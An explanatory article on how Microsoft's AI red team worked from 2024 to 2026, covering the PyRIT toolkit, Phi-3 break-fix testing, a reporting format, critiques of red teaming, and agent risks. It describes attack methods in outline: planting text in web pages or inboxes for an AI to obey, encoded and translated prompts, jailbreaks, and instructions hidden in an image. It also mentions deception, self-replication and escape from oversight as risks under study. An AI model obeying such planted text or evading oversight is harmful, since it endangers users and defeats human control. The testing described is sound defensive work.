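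Microsoft had meanwhile found outside testers by other means. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, over the previous year it worked with ten firms that had general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialized in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to support such evaluations. These arrangements match the 2023 promise much better than the university gifts do, because the specialists assess Microsoft's technology and cover some of the areas the White House named.

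The evidence on self-replication is less clear. Early in 2026 Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework, its policy for the most capable models, to address the risk of people losing control of an AI system. A model that copied itself to other computers would be an obvious example, but Microsoft did not say in its summary of the update whether anyone tests for that ability.

It is also uncertain whether the outside experts were involved at the stage Microsoft had promised. The most likely test of the pledge is MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that Microsoft released to selected customers and then as a public preview in August 2026. In its brief account of that release, Microsoft lists harmful content, risks from autonomous action and cyber misuse as the main concerns, but does not mention an outside red team. Its passage on external evaluation does not name any models.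 Microsoft may well have kept its promise for MAI-Thinking-1, but neither passage establishes that it did.

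## How the team's methods changed from 2024 to 2026

Siva Kumar's advice to repeat attacks takes a long time to follow by hand. Suppose a team tests a chatbot for 15 kinds of harm, in both short and long conversations, while playing two kinds of attacker, for a total of 60 combinations. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 2% of the time, the team would need about 150 attempts at each combination, so it would have to hold and judge 9,000 conversations. In February 2024 Microsoft released a tool that automates much of this work.

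### PyRIT

The Python Risk Identification Toolkit, or PyRIT, is open-source software for testing generative AI systems. It does for generative AI what Counterfit did for older kinds of machine learning. According to Microsoft's announcement (2024), the team began PyRIT in 2022 as a set of separate scripts and added features as it tested more products.

Microsoft also softened the August post's contrast with conventional software, writing only that repeated attacks on such software "would likely yield similar results". It named further sources of variation in AI systems. For example, an application may use different plugins for the same request, and a small change in a prompt's wording can change the reply.

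The toolkit has six components, according to Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*:

- Targets connect PyRIT to whatever receives a message, usually a model or an application. A target can also be an inbox or a web page, where testers plant text to see whether an AI system that reads it will obey.
- Datasets hold prompts and templates for the harms that testers want to look for.
- Converters change a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into speech.
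- Scorers judge the replies, using fixed rules, a classifier or another language model.
- Memory stores each message in its original and converted forms.
- Orchestrators combine the other components into an attack.

In the simplest tests, PyRIT sends a batch of prompts and scores the replies. For longer conversations, a tester gives a goal to a second language model, which plays the attacker. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and a scorer judges whether the attack succeeded. If not, the attacker uses the conversation so far to write its next message. In a test of one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the team generated several thousand harmful prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks.

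People still need to check the scores. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and reported success on the first four of its ten levels. In some of the conversations they printed, however, the scorer accepted a password that was misspelled or missing a letter, because it checked only whether the reply contained a password and not whether the password was correct. Anyone who entered those answers in the game would have noticed the mistake.

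The team also tested Phi-3, a family of language models that Microsoft released openly in 2024. Over six weeks, testers prepared hundreds of prompts and tried them on successive versions of the models. They played a low-skilled attacker, who simply asked for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who used encodings, translation and published jailbreaks. The developers trained the models further to correct the failures, and the red team tested them again. After several rounds of this "break-fix" cycle, Phi-3-mini gave fewer harmful replies in every category.

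The August 2023 post contained no before-and-after results like these. The testers wrote their prompts to provoke harmful replies, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users would see such replies. Lopez Munoz and colleagues do not say whether the last round used new prompts. If it did not, some of the improvement may be specific to the prompts that guided the training.

### A common format for findings

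*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Lopez Munoz and colleagues had put the number of operations at more than 100, perhaps because they were counting products. The products included base models, Copilots, plugins and individual features, and some worked with images or video.

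The team describes each finding under five headings so that it can compare findings from such different products. The table applies these headings to one of the paper's five case studies, which involved an application that used generative AI to process video.

| Heading | What it covers | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An application that accepts video files from users |
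| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A hostile user |
| Techniques | The steps of the attack | Examine the application's services, then upload a specially made file |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

The old version of FFmpeg allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests of the attacker's choosing. A server inside a company's network can often reach systems that outsiders cannot, and the uploaded file could make the server contact those systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without access to the network.

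The generative model had nothing to do with this flaw, so testers who examined only the model would have missed it. A routine check for outdated software might have caught it without an AI red team.

The actor does not have to be hostile. In another case study, testers played distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond. SC Media published Siva Kumar's explanation that a badly tested system could make someone's distress worse or give bad medical advice. The same five headings can describe this kind of failure.

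### From five lessons to eight

Bullwinkel and colleagues kept most of the advice from 2023, but they reorganized it and added points about how to choose and judge tests.

| Lesson in 2025 | Relation to the August 2023 post |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people will use it | Sharpens the advice to test both base models and applications |
| Simple attacks are often enough | New |
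| Red teaming is different from safety benchmarking | New as a lesson, though the post recommended both red teaming and measurement |
| Automation helps testers cover more risks | Develops the advice to repeat attempts |
| Human judgment remains essential | New |
| Responsible AI harms are widespread but hard to measure | Sharpens the lessons on wider scope and ordinary users |
| Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | Sharpens the lesson on wider scope |
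| The work of securing AI is never complete | Combines the lessons on constant change and defense in depth |

The first lesson is to begin with the harm a product could cause and work back to possible attacks. The same model may help one customer write fiction and another summarize medical records, and an invented detail matters far more in the medical summary. A model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. A small model may be unable to read an encoded request that a larger one would understand and answer.

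The red team's second lesson is that real attackers can often manage with simpler methods than the gradient-based attacks that dominated academic research. Gradients show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Using them to design an attack usually requires access to the model's internal workings and a lot of computing power. In one case study, testers instead got past a model's safeguards by placing written instructions inside an image.

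This lesson is consistent with Microsoft's complaint in 2021 that academic work oversimplified the problem. But Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how often simple attacks succeeded where gradient methods failed, and PyRIT includes a gradient-based attack. The lesson is reasonable advice on where to start, but it does not show that gradient methods are useless.

The third lesson is about benchmarking, which means giving models a fixed set of tests and comparing their scores. Like other systematic measurement, benchmarking covers only known harms, so when a more persuasive model appeared, the red team investigated whether a criminal could use it to automate scams. In practice, benchmarking and red teaming overlap. The Phi-3 testers also compared the model's scores with those of other models in 15 categories they had chosen beforehand, which fits the ordinary definition of benchmarking.

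When it released the paper, Microsoft gave three reasons for keeping people involved in red teaming. It wrote that language models can recognize hate speech but are less reliable at assessing specialized material in fields such as medicine and biological weapons. It added that testers need to know how the meaning of harm varies between cultures and to understand how a distressed person might feel. The first reason will probably weaken as models improve, but the other two are likely to last longer because they partly concern whom a company should consult before deciding that a reply is acceptable.

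In the final lesson, the team gives up the idea of a completely safe system. It aims to make attacks cost more than attackers could gain, by repeatedly testing and repairing the system. Microsoft also called for government action to deter attackers. The economic argument works well for criminals who want money, but it is less convincing for the bored teenager whom Siva Kumar's team imitates, because the teenager loses almost nothing by spending time on an attack. It also does not apply to ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

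### Whether red teaming can support the claims made for it

By early 2024, governments and companies were relying on red teaming as evidence of safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, mentioned it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the term was too vague for red teaming to serve as such evidence. They examined six exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what the testers should report.

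All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half produced public examples of the harmful behavior. Feffer and colleagues suggested that conflicting interests might keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while outsiders who did recommend it would often have no power to enforce it. They also noticed that testers with little time tended to return to whichever harms were easiest to produce.

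Six cases are too few to show how often red teaming changes a decision. Feffer and colleagues found them through news stories and public reports, which would be unlikely to mention a company that quietly abandoned a model after testing. They wrote that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They proposed a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

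Bullwinkel and colleagues cited this paper when acknowledging skepticism about whether red teaming works, and they set out to address some of the concerns. Their five headings answer several of the proposed questions, such as what the testers examined and which attacker they had in mind. Their lesson on benchmarking also somewhat clarifies the term "red teaming".

The harder questions on Feffer and colleagues' list concern decisions. They wanted testers to state how much risk would be acceptable, what the exercise cost, who would see the results and who had to act on them. The five headings don't cover any of this. The case studies don't name the products, and none describes a release that the team prevented. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to standardize methods and reporting as an open question. Their reply therefore explains the team's work much better than the 2023 post did, but it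 gives outsiders little help in deciding whether a particular product is safe.

A second group of critics wanted red teaming to cover more. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the organizations and people around them. They proposed "micro-level" testing of the model and "macro-level" examination of the whole system across seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needed AI. Lawyers, managers and experts in the product's subject would take part alongside technical staff.

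The charge of concentrating on models does not fit Microsoft's team well. In 2023 Siva Kumar had recommended testing applications, and the FFmpeg flaw was in ordinary software. The criticism about timing is stronger, because all the work Bullwinkel and colleagues described involved systems that had already been built. A red team consulted earlier might have questioned the plan to open Bing Chat to the public without a limit on conversation length.

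But the proposal would make the first group's problem worse. If red teaming includes legal review, product strategy and plans for retiring the product, a company that says it has red-teamed a product tells the public even less about what it did. Companies could give this wider work another name and keep "red teaming" for adversarial tests.

### Agents and frontier models in 2026

The team's scope has continued to grow. Tori Westerhoff, a principal AI security researcher on the team, said in Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* (March 2026) that the team's work ranged from single product features to frontier models, the most capable available. The article listed chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the team's concerns, along with loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. By June the team included a psychologist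 and a bioweapons specialist, Siva Kumar told CSO Online.

In 2025 Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that before releasing a base model, Microsoft would "ensure" that the model could not inadvertently provide a recipe for spreading a deadly toxin through the air. His team's eighth lesson does not support such a strong promise, since no set of safeguards removes that risk entirely.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have also changed the work by requiring testers to check what a system did, not just what it wrote. CSO Online cited the case of an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved travelers, for which the airline was held responsible. An agent connected to the airline's payment system might have sent the money itself. Agents also make prompt injection more dangerous, because an instruction hidden in an email could lead to an action instead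 of just a bad reply.

Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that agents combine the risks of conventional software with those of AI. Microsoft still has separate red teams for the two, but they work together more and more closely. Bryan also repeated the 2023 advice to test a system many times and under varying conditions.

Loss of control is the part of this wider scope with the least public detail. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed as an open question how to test models for deception and self-replication. When Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, it included "alignment failures", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, among the subjects of modern red teaming, but it did not describe a test for them or report any results.
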